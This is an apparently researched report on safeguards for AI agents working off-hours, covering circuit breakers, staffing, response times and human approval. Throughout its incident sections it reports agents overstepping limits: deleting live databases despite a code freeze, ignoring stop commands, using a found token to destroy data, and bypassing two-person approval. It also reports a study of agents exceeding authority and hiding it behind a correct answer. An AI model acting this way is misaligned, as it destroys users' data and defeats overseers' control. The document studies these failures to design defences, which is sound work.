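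The exchanges chose 20% because the private night venues already used it and one figure for every share would be easy to understand. They left out automatic pauses because a pause helps only if it brings in more traders. During the day, a pause gives people time to reconsider and place new orders before an auction. The exchanges expect too few orders at night for an auction to work, so a share that stops trading stays stopped until the night session ends. The SEC accepted this reasoning because trading would resume when there are likely to be more buyers and sellers.

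The night limits are therefore wider than the daytime ones but less flexible. By day, a share that stays at its limit for 15 seconds must stop trading, but at night someone at its main exchange has to decide whether to halt it. To use this power at three in the morning, an exchange needs someone awake who can judge the situation.

Exchanges add limits of their own. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes Nasdaq's. At night, Nasdaq accepts only orders that state a price. Day and night, it rejects any order priced beyond the best current quote by more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater. If the lowest asking price is $100, Nasdaq rejects an offer to buy at more than $110. The check doesn't apply when there is no quote, which is more likely when few people are trading. Firms must also use a separate connection for the night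 session, so nobody can trade at night through a daytime connection left running by mistake.

Index futures already have overnight limits. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, S&P 500 futures fell 5% overnight and reached CME's limit. The stock market then opened and fell 7% within minutes. The limit postponed part of the fall until more people were trading, but did not prevent it. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7% and added a breaker triggered by moves of 3.5%, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*.

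There are no results yet from overnight trading on the stock exchanges. Using data from one private venue, the exchanges estimated that the bands would affect about one security a night and less than 0.1% of trading volume. This may be an underestimate, because the data leave out orders the venue had already rejected. The exchanges plan to review the bands in 2027, and may then narrow them and let them move with the price.

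The decision is still an important precedent, because a cautious regulator preferred automatic limits to closed hours. But demand from investors in Asia and competition from round-the-clock digital-asset markets also drove the longer hours, so the decision is weak evidence that automatic limits are as safe as waiting. Such limits also don't replace staff everywhere, since EU firms must monitor their trading algorithms whenever the algorithms are sending orders.

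### What to count in an agent's work

A breaker for an agent needs a quantity that changes early when something goes wrong and that the agent can't falsify. The gate between the agent and its tools is a good place to count, because every action passes through it. Several quantities are easy to record there:

- Deletions per minute can reveal a clean-up that has spread beyond its intended folder.
- Money moved per hour and per night limits the total loss from many small payments.
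- Messages to new outside recipients can reveal a mistaken mailing or a leak.
- Refused actions show that an agent is confused, or is trying to get around its permissions.

Refused actions are especially useful as a signal for halting an agent because they do no harm themselves. An agent that tries a forbidden command 30 times in a minute can be stopped before it finds one that works. Watching for refusals is close to Chen's advice to look for disorder directly instead of waiting for a large fall in prices.

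As in the markets, a breaker needs to limit the total as well as the speed. If it trips only at 100 deletions a minute, an agent that makes 90 a minute from 17:00 until 09:00 will delete 86,400 records without triggering it. A second limit of, say, 1,000 deletions a night would stop the agent after about 11 minutes.

An organisation that limits each agent also needs a limit on all of them together. Fifty agents that may each spend £1,000 an hour can spend £50,000 an hour in total, which matters if they share the same faulty instructions. But a single breaker for all the agents can stop too much. Brooker (2022) describes this problem in a post on circuit breakers in software, which stop sending requests to a service that seems to be failing. Suppose a database stores customers on separate machines by the first letter of their names, and only the machine for A to H is overloaded. Cutting off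 the whole database would deny service to Jane and Tracy, whose machines still work, but leaving it connected would not help the customers on the overloaded machine. Stock exchanges deal with this by combining price bands for each share with a breaker for the whole market. An organisation could similarly stop one agent at a low threshold and all of them at a much higher one.

Tight thresholds also cause false alarms. If each of 50 agents has a 1% chance of tripping its breaker by mistake on a given night, at least one will trip on about 40% of nights. Staff who keep finding false alarms may raise the thresholds too far or stop investigating. Thresholds should therefore follow each job's normal pattern. For example, an agent that pays suppliers should have a higher limit at the end of the month.

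It is uncertain whether agents would produce a magnet effect. Traders rush to sell before a halt because it could leave them holding shares they no longer want, and an agent has no such investment to protect. But agents that share a spending allowance might compete to finish their tasks before it runs out, and an agent that can see how much it has left might hurry or postpone its checks. Giving each agent its own allowance and hiding the remaining amount from it would be a sensible precaution.

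### Who may restart a halted agent

A daytime trading pause can end after a few minutes because thousands of people use the time to think. When an agent stops at three in the morning, perhaps nobody is thinking about the problem, and an agent that restarts by itself will probably repeat the mistake. Suppose the agent that sends wrong refunds restarts automatically after 15 minutes with a fresh £2,000 allowance. If the night team takes ninety minutes to respond, the agent will have used up five allowances by then, losing £10,000.

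The overnight rule for shares is therefore a better model than the daytime one. The agent should stay stopped until a person with the authority and knowledge to judge the problem restarts it, and no agent should be able to restart itself or another agent. The person should see which limit triggered the stop and what the agent did beforehand, then decide how much allowance it gets for the rest of the night. If nobody is on duty, the agent waits until morning. The breaker then works like a staffed-hours rule that applies only after something has gone wrong, so agents working normally lose no time.

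A halt can allow some activity to continue. During a trading pause nobody can trade, but exchanges can still display buy and sell orders, and in March 2020 several let traders enter and cancel orders during the halts. A halted agent could likewise keep reading and drafting, and cancel actions that had not yet taken effect. Protective actions should have a separate limit, so that a halt caused by faulty refunds doesn't stop the agent from isolating an infected machine.

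### Why a breaker misses a single catastrophic action

Most breakers respond to patterns that take several actions to appear. The agent at PocketOS destroyed the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A breaker set to trip at ten deletions a minute would not have tripped before the data was gone, and even one that tripped after the first deletion would have been too late.

Price bands can stop a single bad trade because the exchange checks the price before the trade happens. The equivalent for agents is a limit on the size of each action, such as £500 per refund or 100 records per deletion. The gate has to calculate the size before the action runs, for example by querying the database for the number of records a command would delete. Size limits matter for people too, since Citigroup's costly trading error of 2022 began with one mistyped order.

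Software cannot easily measure the size of some of the worst actions. A message that contains one password looks much like any other message, and deleting a company's only copy of a contract counts as one deletion. A breaker can limit only what the agent does afterwards. For such actions, an organisation needs a control that works before the first one takes effect, such as an approval gate, a hold or an action window.

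## How much slower people respond at night, at weekends and on holidays

Restricting an agent to staffed hours prevents harm only if people respond faster in those hours than outside them. AWS bases its deployment windows on that assumption but gives no figures for its own engineers, and little public data exists from anyone else. Large cloud operators publish detailed accounts of individual outages, which show how long one response took but not how long it would have taken at another hour. The most useful figures come from vendors of incident-management software, who have an interest in making slow responses look like a problem.

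### On-call response by hour

In *What does good incident management look like?*, the vendor incident.io analysed more than 100,000 incidents at companies ranging from ten-person startups to some of the largest in the US. It measured the time from the first alert to the first message a person wrote in the incident's chat channel. This is a better measure than the time to acknowledge an alert, because a half-awake engineer can press "acknowledge" and go back to sleep. The typical delay was four to five minutes, and nearly twice as long overnight.

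The difference is much smaller than in the example used so far, where a team takes ten minutes by day and ninety at night. incident.io advises small and mid-sized companies to confirm that an incident is real within 15 minutes of an alert. If a company takes 15 minutes by day and four or five minutes longer at night, it will need about 20 minutes at night. Waiting for daytime would then help only with actions that become irreversible between about 15 and 20 minutes after the alert.

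But these are typical times, and the slowest responses matter more for irreversible actions. incident.io suggests that the first person called should miss fewer than 20% of alerts. If that person missed one in five, and the system waited 15 minutes before calling a backup, a fifth of responses would start at least 15 minutes late, but the median would barely change. All the companies in the data use incident software, so they are probably better organised than most. The analysis doesn't report weekends or holidays separately.

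An organisation with nobody on call takes far longer to respond. The table is based on an office that works from nine to five, Monday to Friday.

| Who responds outside office hours | Extra delay |
|---|---|
| A team at work in another time zone | Little or none |
| An engineer on call | Typically four or five minutes, occasionally much more |
| Nobody, on a weeknight | Up to 16 hours |
| Nobody, over a weekend | Up to 64 hours |
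| Nobody, over Christmas 2026 in England | Up to 112 hours |

The Christmas figure covers 17:00 on Thursday 24 December to 09:00 on Tuesday 29 December, because the Monday is also a public holiday. The case for keeping irreversible actions to staffed hours is therefore much stronger for a small company whose staff all go home than for one with an on-call rota. The small company could also remove most of the delay by putting somebody on call.

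### The time needed to stop an agent

Stopping the agent can be the quickest part of the response. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other parts of the company's infrastructure fail. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops.

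The 35 seconds run from the decision to halt, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem, reach someone and understand what is happening. If a person takes 15 minutes to reach that decision by day and 20 at night, the halt takes up less than 4% of the total time in both cases. Having someone awake at night would save about five minutes, compared with 35 seconds for making the halt instant.

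Some actions finish before even this system can stop them. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds, so a halt that took 35 seconds would have come too late even if somebody had ordered it as the deletion began. Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily cancel a command the model has already sent to another system.

### Why an engineer on call is slower than one at work

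The time to a first message understates how much worse people respond at night, because the person replying may have just woken up. People are often groggy and perform poorly after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. In a 1999 experiment, Bruck and Pisani used a fire alarm to wake 12 volunteers during the night, then had them direct firefighting in a computer simulation. In the first three minutes, the quality of their decisions fell to as little as 51% of normal. After half an hour, it could still be 20% below normal.

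People think less clearly just after waking, even when they have slept well. In 2006, Wertz and colleagues gave addition problems to nine volunteers who had slept well for several nights. The volunteers did worse just after waking than at any point in the next 26 hours, when they stayed awake. The worst effects passed within about ten minutes, though milder ones can last for up to two hours.

Both experiments were small, and neither tested engineers on familiar equipment. But an engineer who joins an incident nine minutes after being woken by an alert will probably still be impaired when making their first decisions. Night alerts should therefore require only one simple decision, such as whether to halt the agent, and diagnosis should wait until the engineer is more alert or a colleague has joined. An unnecessary halt usually does much less harm than a mistaken repair.

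Engineers at work can also ask the people around them for help. FireHydrant's *The Incident Benchmark Report*, from another vendor, found that an average of eight people worked on each high-severity incident. At night, somebody has to wake these people, and the response may have to wait for the slowest of them. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes. If the repair needs an engineer, a database specialist and a manager who can approve emergency access, the chance that all three answer in time is about 51% (0.8³).

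An organisation can reduce this problem by giving the on-call engineer enough access and authority to stop an agent without anyone else. Repairing the damage may still take several people, but it can often wait until they are awake.

### Whether night incidents are comparable

A large difference between day and night response times wouldn't prove that the hour caused it, because different things go wrong at night. Of the 53,034 incidents FireHydrant counted between 2019 and 2022, only 4,091 (7.7%) fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Incidents were most common from Tuesday to Thursday, between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern Time.

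This pattern has at least two explanations. Engineers change less at weekends, so they may cause fewer faults. Fewer people are also around to notice faults, so a minor one that starts on Saturday may go unrecorded until Monday. In that case, the data would leave out some of the slowest weekend responses.

Average response times can also mislead when the mix of minor and serious faults differs between day and night. Suppose a team fixes minor faults in 10 minutes and serious ones in 60, at any hour. By day it records 90 minor faults and 10 serious ones, averaging 15 minutes. At night it ignores most minor faults and records 10 of each kind, averaging 35 minutes. The team would seem more than twice as slow at night, even though it fixed each kind of fault equally fast.

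An organisation can avoid this problem by running drills. It could give a harmless test agent a task that looks dangerous, trigger the same alert at random hours, and time how long staff take to halt the agent. Because the timing is random, night drills are no harder than daytime ones, so any consistent difference in halting time must come from the response. Measuring holiday responses would require holding some drills on holidays, which staff may resent.

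### Weekend deaths in hospitals

Researchers have studied the same problem in hospitals, where there is much more data. In 2001, Bell and Redelmeier examined 3.8 million emergency admissions in Ontario. Of the 100 conditions that caused the most deaths, 23 had higher in-hospital death rates among patients who arrived at a weekend, and none had significantly lower rates. Among patients with a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, a burst in the body's main artery, 42% of weekend arrivals died, compared with 36% of weekday arrivals.

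In 2015, Freemantle and colleagues found a similar pattern in England. Patients admitted on a Saturday were about 10% more likely to die within 30 days than those admitted on a Wednesday, and patients admitted on a Sunday about 15% more likely. Freemantle and colleagues warned against assuming that hospitals could have prevented the extra deaths, though an obvious possible cause is that fewer senior doctors work at weekends.

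In 2016, Aldridge and colleagues compared 115 English hospital trusts to test whether a shortage of specialists caused the extra weekend deaths. Specialists spent about half as many hours on each emergency patient on Sundays as on Wednesdays, but mortality did not rise more at the trusts that reduced specialist cover the most.

Other researchers found that patients admitted at weekends were sicker. Walker and colleagues studied about 500,000 emergency admissions in Oxford and used routine blood tests to measure how ill patients were on arrival. Differences in the test results explained about a third of the extra deaths among Saturday admissions, half of those on Sundays and 87% of those on public holidays. Meacock and colleagues found that English hospitals admitted fewer of the people who came to them at weekends, so those they admitted were sicker on average. When the researchers counted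 everyone who attended an emergency department, the death rate was no higher at weekends.

This research gives strong reason not to read too much into raw comparisons between weekdays and weekends. Every hospital in these studies had doctors and nurses at work all weekend, so the research doesn't show that staffing is unimportant. Halving the number of specialists is a much smaller change than having nobody to respond until Monday. The findings are most relevant to organisations that already have some staff at work around the clock and are deciding whether an agent should wait for the rest.

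### Citigroup's error on a bank holiday

On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share-index units instead of the one for their dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, which supervises the soundness of large British banks, give the times.

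| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own automated trades hands over to another desk |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | A box with 711 warnings appears, and the trader overrides those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 | The orders reach the trading algorithm, which raises 284 alerts within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position and starts to investigate |
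| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A separate risk team emails the covering desk about the incident |

The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The cancellation came nearly 14 minutes after the first alerts, and noticing the problem took more than ten of those minutes.

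The alerts should have led to a much faster response. They linked all 284 orders to one desk and one trader, and the PRA concluded that the trader could have cancelled immediately if the covering desk had escalated the alerts. Assuming an even pace, the algorithm was selling about $100 million of shares a minute, so cancelling even a few minutes earlier would have made a large difference. The risk team didn't send its email until 20 minutes after the cancellation because its own monitoring system had filtered out most of the alerts. When nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up. The FCA called the firm's real-time monitoring ineffective and too slow.

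Staffing did contribute. According to the FCA, the usual monitoring desk was understaffed, and one of its jobs had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Because of scheduled leave that morning, a desk that normally monitored orders from outside clients was covering the work. When prices fell, this desk was busy answering clients' questions about the fall and didn't realise that the firm's own orders might be involved.

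The notices don't show that the holiday caused this. Neither links the leave to the bank holiday or suggests that the desk would have had its usual staff on an ordinary Monday. The PRA does mention public holidays as a risk, but because fewer people trade on them, so a faulty order can move prices further.

One afternoon in May 2021, a software fault made Citigroup's system generate about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after the system had generated more than a million. In 2022, the trader cancelled the order less than four minutes after noticing that something was wrong. The two faults were too different to show which hours are safer, but the 2021 response was slow even though it happened on a working afternoon.

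Both regulators put more weight on a missing limit than on staffing. Citigroup's New York desk had for years automatically blocked any basket of shares above a set total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had no such block, and the FCA found that one would have prevented the incident. The existing automatic controls also halted far more of the order than the people watching did. They blocked $255 billion before it reached the algorithm and suspended another $163 billion while the algorithm was running.

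A staffed-hours rule might not have helped either, because even a live roster would have listed the monitoring work as covered. A roster used by an agent should record whether the people on duty regularly do this work and can recognise a problem, since a stand-in with a login may still miss it.

### What round-the-clock cover costs

An organisation can pay for staff at all hours instead of making agents wait. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends having two people on call at all times, a first responder and a backup, with nobody on call for more than a quarter of their time. A team in one place therefore needs at least eight engineers (2 ÷ 0.25). If two sites in different time zones share the work, the book recommends at least six engineers at each, or 12 in total, but each site can then cover the other's nights during its own daytime.

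These engineers have other work and may be asleep when an alert arrives. Having someone awake and watching at all times costs more. If a full-time employee is available for 32 hours a week after holidays, illness and training, covering one position for all 168 hours takes 5.25 people. An office that already covers 40 hours would need four more people for the remaining 128. At £80,000 each, including employment costs, that comes to £320,000 a year.

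Whether the extra staff are worth the expense depends on what the organisation would otherwise do at night. In the earlier example, where the team took 80 minutes longer to respond at night, each night job added about £13 to the expected cost, so the extra staff would pay for themselves at about 24,000 night jobs a year. If an on-call engineer already responds only four and a half minutes slower than by day, each night job adds 75p, and the break-even point rises to more than 400,000 night jobs a year. Most organisations would spend less by setting up an on-call rota and making the riskiest jobs wait until morning.

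Teams in different time zones cover nights better than weekends, because Saturday afternoon in London is also Saturday in San Francisco and Singapore. Sunday is easier because it is a working day in some countries, including Saudi Arabia. Public holidays vary more between countries, but they can coincide. Monday 2 May 2022 was a holiday in both the UK and Singapore, and it was 3:54 a.m. in New York when the Citigroup trader entered the order.

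## Whether a person on hand stops an agent's mistake

Paying people to be available at night prevents harm only if they can stop an agent's mistakes in time. Four widely reported deletions by AI agents between July 2025 and April 2026 suggest that this is often difficult. Nobody stopped the agent in any of the four cases before it had deleted something important, although in at least two the owner was using it when it went wrong.

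Replit's agent deleted records belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. An OpenClaw agent deleted the emails of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on working with data. Cursor, another coding agent, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to run their businesses.

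| | Replit | Yue's inbox | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and hour | July 2025, hour unclear | Monday 23 February 2026, about 18:00 | Thursday 26 February 2026, about 23:00 | Friday 24 April 2026, afternoon |
| Was anyone present? | Unclear | Yes, on a phone | Yes, at the computer | Founder responded within ten minutes |
| Time until the data was gone | Seconds, according to the agent | Batches over at least three minutes | Unclear | About nine seconds |
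| Time to notice | Unclear | A minute or so | Probably minutes | Under ten minutes |
| Time to recover | Unclear, but the user restored the data | Unclear | About 24 hours | More than 30 hours |
| Control that would have changed the outcome | A freeze enforced outside the agent | An approval gate outside the agent | A hold on deletions | A hold on deletions |

A staffed-hours rule would probably have changed little in these three incidents. PocketOS lost its data on a working afternoon. In a separate incident, Yue was available to intervene. At DataTalks.Club, even 23:00 counted as staffed, because the one person who runs its systems was awake and working on them.

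All three databases were eventually restored because a copy of each survived. The owners either didn't know about the copy or had reason to think they couldn't use it.

### Instructions that the agents did not follow

On his ninth day of testing Replit, Lemkin found that its agent had deleted his live database. He had declared a "code and action freeze", and his instructions forbade any change without explicit permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) reports that the agent removed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong because models generate such explanations after the event.

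The freeze was only text that the agent read. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions, whereas a real boundary would make the action impossible. Fortune reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect live data whether or not anyone is watching. Lemkin helped mainly with the recovery, by trying the rollback that the agent had wrongly said was impossible.

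Yue had also clearly told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained so much text that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

A screenshot shows that she reacted quickly. At 18:00 she asked the agent what it was doing, at 18:01 she told it not to do that, and at 18:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands until she reached the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the program. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates this to 23 February.

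Yue took perhaps a minute to notice and understand the problem, so a more alert person could hardly have done better from a phone. She needed a stop button that cut off the agent's access to her mailbox whether or not the agent obeyed her messages. An email tool that required her approval before deleting anything would have been better still, because it would have kept working after the agent lost her instruction.

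The damage may also have been less permanent than Wang and colleagues reported, because at least one command in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days.

### A command that the owner allowed

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club's course platform alone. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he gives an hour-by-hour account of an evening when he stopped one mistake but let a much worse one through.

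Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud systems and records them in a state file. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With no record of the existing systems, Terraform began to create everything again. Grigorev saw that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the run partway. He could stop it in time because creating resources is slow and duplicates do little harm until someone removes them.

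He then told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer, and he didn't notice the agent unpack it into the working folder. Terraform's record now listed the live course platform. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which removes everything on record, because this was simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this made sense and let the agent run the command, which deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

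In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he saw the command and didn't stop it. He had also turned off the agent's permission prompts, but a prompt might not have helped, because the command looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know the state file had changed. A prompt that listed what the command would delete, starting with the live database, would have given him a much better chance of catching the mistake.

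The late hour mainly affected the recovery. Grigorev's contact at AWS didn't reply around midnight, and his support plan didn't let him report a technical fault. He upgraded to a plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS answered in 40 minutes. By about 00:30, support staff had found a copy of the database that he couldn't see. The late hour therefore accounts for at most ninety minutes of delay up to that point. AWS then took until about 22:00 the next day to restore the copy. Its specialists may have worked more slowly overnight, but the timeline doesn't show this.

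Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs it himself. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup and checks that the database works. Only the manual review depends on his attention.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it hit a login problem. Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a password that programs use, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

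Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. If the 48-hour hold on Railway's website had also covered its API, Crane could have cancelled the deletion with almost two days to spare.

An action window in PocketOS's own systems wouldn't have helped, even if it had excluded Friday afternoons. The agent sent its request straight to Railway with a token it had found, so it would have bypassed any gate between itself and its usual tools. The control had to be at Railway's end, where every request arrives, or in the token itself. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but its website didn't make clear which kind to choose.

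Having people at work did not guarantee a quick recovery either. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars they had booked, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails.

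Railway later recovered the data. It keeps separate backups away from its main servers, but the deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable. A Railway employee told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer, who was available, thought somebody was already working on the request.

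### How often people catch a dangerous command

Incident reports rarely include mistakes people catch, so a controlled test is a better guide to how often people catch them. Anthropic ran one before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode automatically checks an agent's actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm, did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

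The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often one caught what the other missed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

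In this trial, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also became less careful as the prompts accumulated. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked only about 5%. Auto mode's rate stayed the same throughout. This decline is often called approval fatigue, and it affects people at any hour. If an organisation's agents queued 80 irreversible actions overnight for somebody to approve at nine in the morning, and the same decline applied, the reviewer would be least careful with the last 30.

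In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe and approving them is correct, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, as Grigorev's were.

The trial's testers may have paid less attention than an engineer would to a live database, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the test environment. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so the trial is weak evidence about commands like Grigorev's that looked sensible. The article gives no comparable figure for how often auto mode blocks harmless commands. Anthropic also sells the product, and the results support a change it wanted to make.

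Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the sessions.

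Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which is consistent with the trial. An automatic check that misses 11% of dangerous commands isn't enough protection for a company's only database, and a person who reviews three commands a week may be much more careful than one who has just answered 50 prompts.

Another experiment suggests that people can do considerably better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who were asked to approve or refuse actions while an agent worked let through 96 of the 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond its task. They refused about 60%, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's trial. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that people's vigilance depends heavily on the setting.

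The same experiment tested whether people could avoid the problem by writing permission rules in advance, and those who did so performed worse. In the initial sample, they blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions as they came up, although only 16 people in that sample wrote rules. When an overreaching action did produce a prompt, the rule-writers approved it 66.8% of the time. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

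### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

People examine plans much more critically than single commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch 39% of harmful ones, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous.

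An organisation could use this to ask a manager for one decision about a night's work instead of dozens. Before leaving, the manager could approve a plan to delete three named archives and pay 12 listed invoices. The gate would then allow those actions overnight and hold anything else. If the gate didn't check actions against the plan, the approval would offer little protection, because agents often improvise. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a storage volume only after it met the login problem, so a plan for its routine task would not have mentioned the deletion.

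The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions, because having a second engineer on duty makes no difference if the agent's permissions let it proceed without asking. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours in December 2025. AWS normally required two people to agree to a change to live systems. Kiro had inherited the elevated access of the engineer who assigned it a bug to fix, which let it bypass that requirement and delete the environment it was working on.

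### How often agents exceed their authority

A person can do other work and answer when the agent asks a question, instead of reviewing every action. This takes far less attention, but it relies on the agent to recognise the limits of its authority.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents on 286 simulated tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post a reply from the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply that included sensitive code, then reported the correct fix.

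The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its judgements about authority.

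These tasks included conditions that make agents more likely to overstep, such as vague instructions or a permitted route that takes longer than a forbidden one. The environment also did not block the forbidden actions. The 19.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday work, but it does show that current models can't be relied on to stay within their authority when nothing else enforces it.

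Overstepping can also be hard to notice. Agents completed 6,327 of the runs but exceeded their authority in 19.1% of those. A manager who checked in the morning only whether the work was done would have missed all of these cases.

Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. But it doesn't prove that asking prevented mistakes, because an agent that asks questions may be more cautious in other ways.

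The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It didn't monitor the agent, but it was always available to answer, had precise goals and was instructed to refuse every forbidden action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unavailable or tired of confirming things. If an agent asks for confirmation at night and nobody answers, any benefit depends on whether the agent waits. Each run was limited to about five minutes, so the study can't show whether agents overstep more when they work all night.

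### When being present makes a difference

People have the best chance of preventing harm that builds up gradually. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. A financial company's agent found a corrupted ledger entry and kept trying to correct it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. If the cost rose evenly over an hour, it grew by about $830 a minute. Somebody who stopped the agent after 15 minutes would have limited the bill to about $12,500, or to about $16,700 after 20 minutes. A spending cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent in just over a minute without anyone present.

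When an agent works faster than people can react, a person on hand can mostly only help with the recovery. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the post, so the story may not be reliable. At the claimed speed, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 files.

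Even when people have time to react, they may be unable to stop the agent. Yue, for example, could not do so from her phone. Of the 242 incidents in which the agent led the work, Wang and colleagues classed 17 as failed attempts to stop the agent or hand control to a person.

How much people can speed up a recovery depends on whether a copy survives and who can restore it. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the hosting company, not the owner, could restore the data. An organisation that limits risky deletions to its own working hours should therefore check that its supplier's recovery staff are available then too. It could also test the restoration beforehand, as Grigorev now does every night, so that its own staff can do it without waiting for anyone.

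Even an immediate response may achieve little if there is no usable copy of what the agent deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish incident that became public in October 2026. An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished season of a competition show, and the backup system had failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. It isn't clear from the reports whether this deletion or the other two cases from autumn 2026 happened at night, so these cases can't show whether agents do more damage when people are asleep.

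Having a person on hand helps least when the harm is a disclosure that needs no approval. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, somebody sent a financial firm's agent a request worded as routine administration, and the agent exported 45,000 customer records. The system logged the export only after the data had left. Staff who read the log a minute later could have warned customers sooner, but they couldn't have recovered the records.

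## What waiting costs

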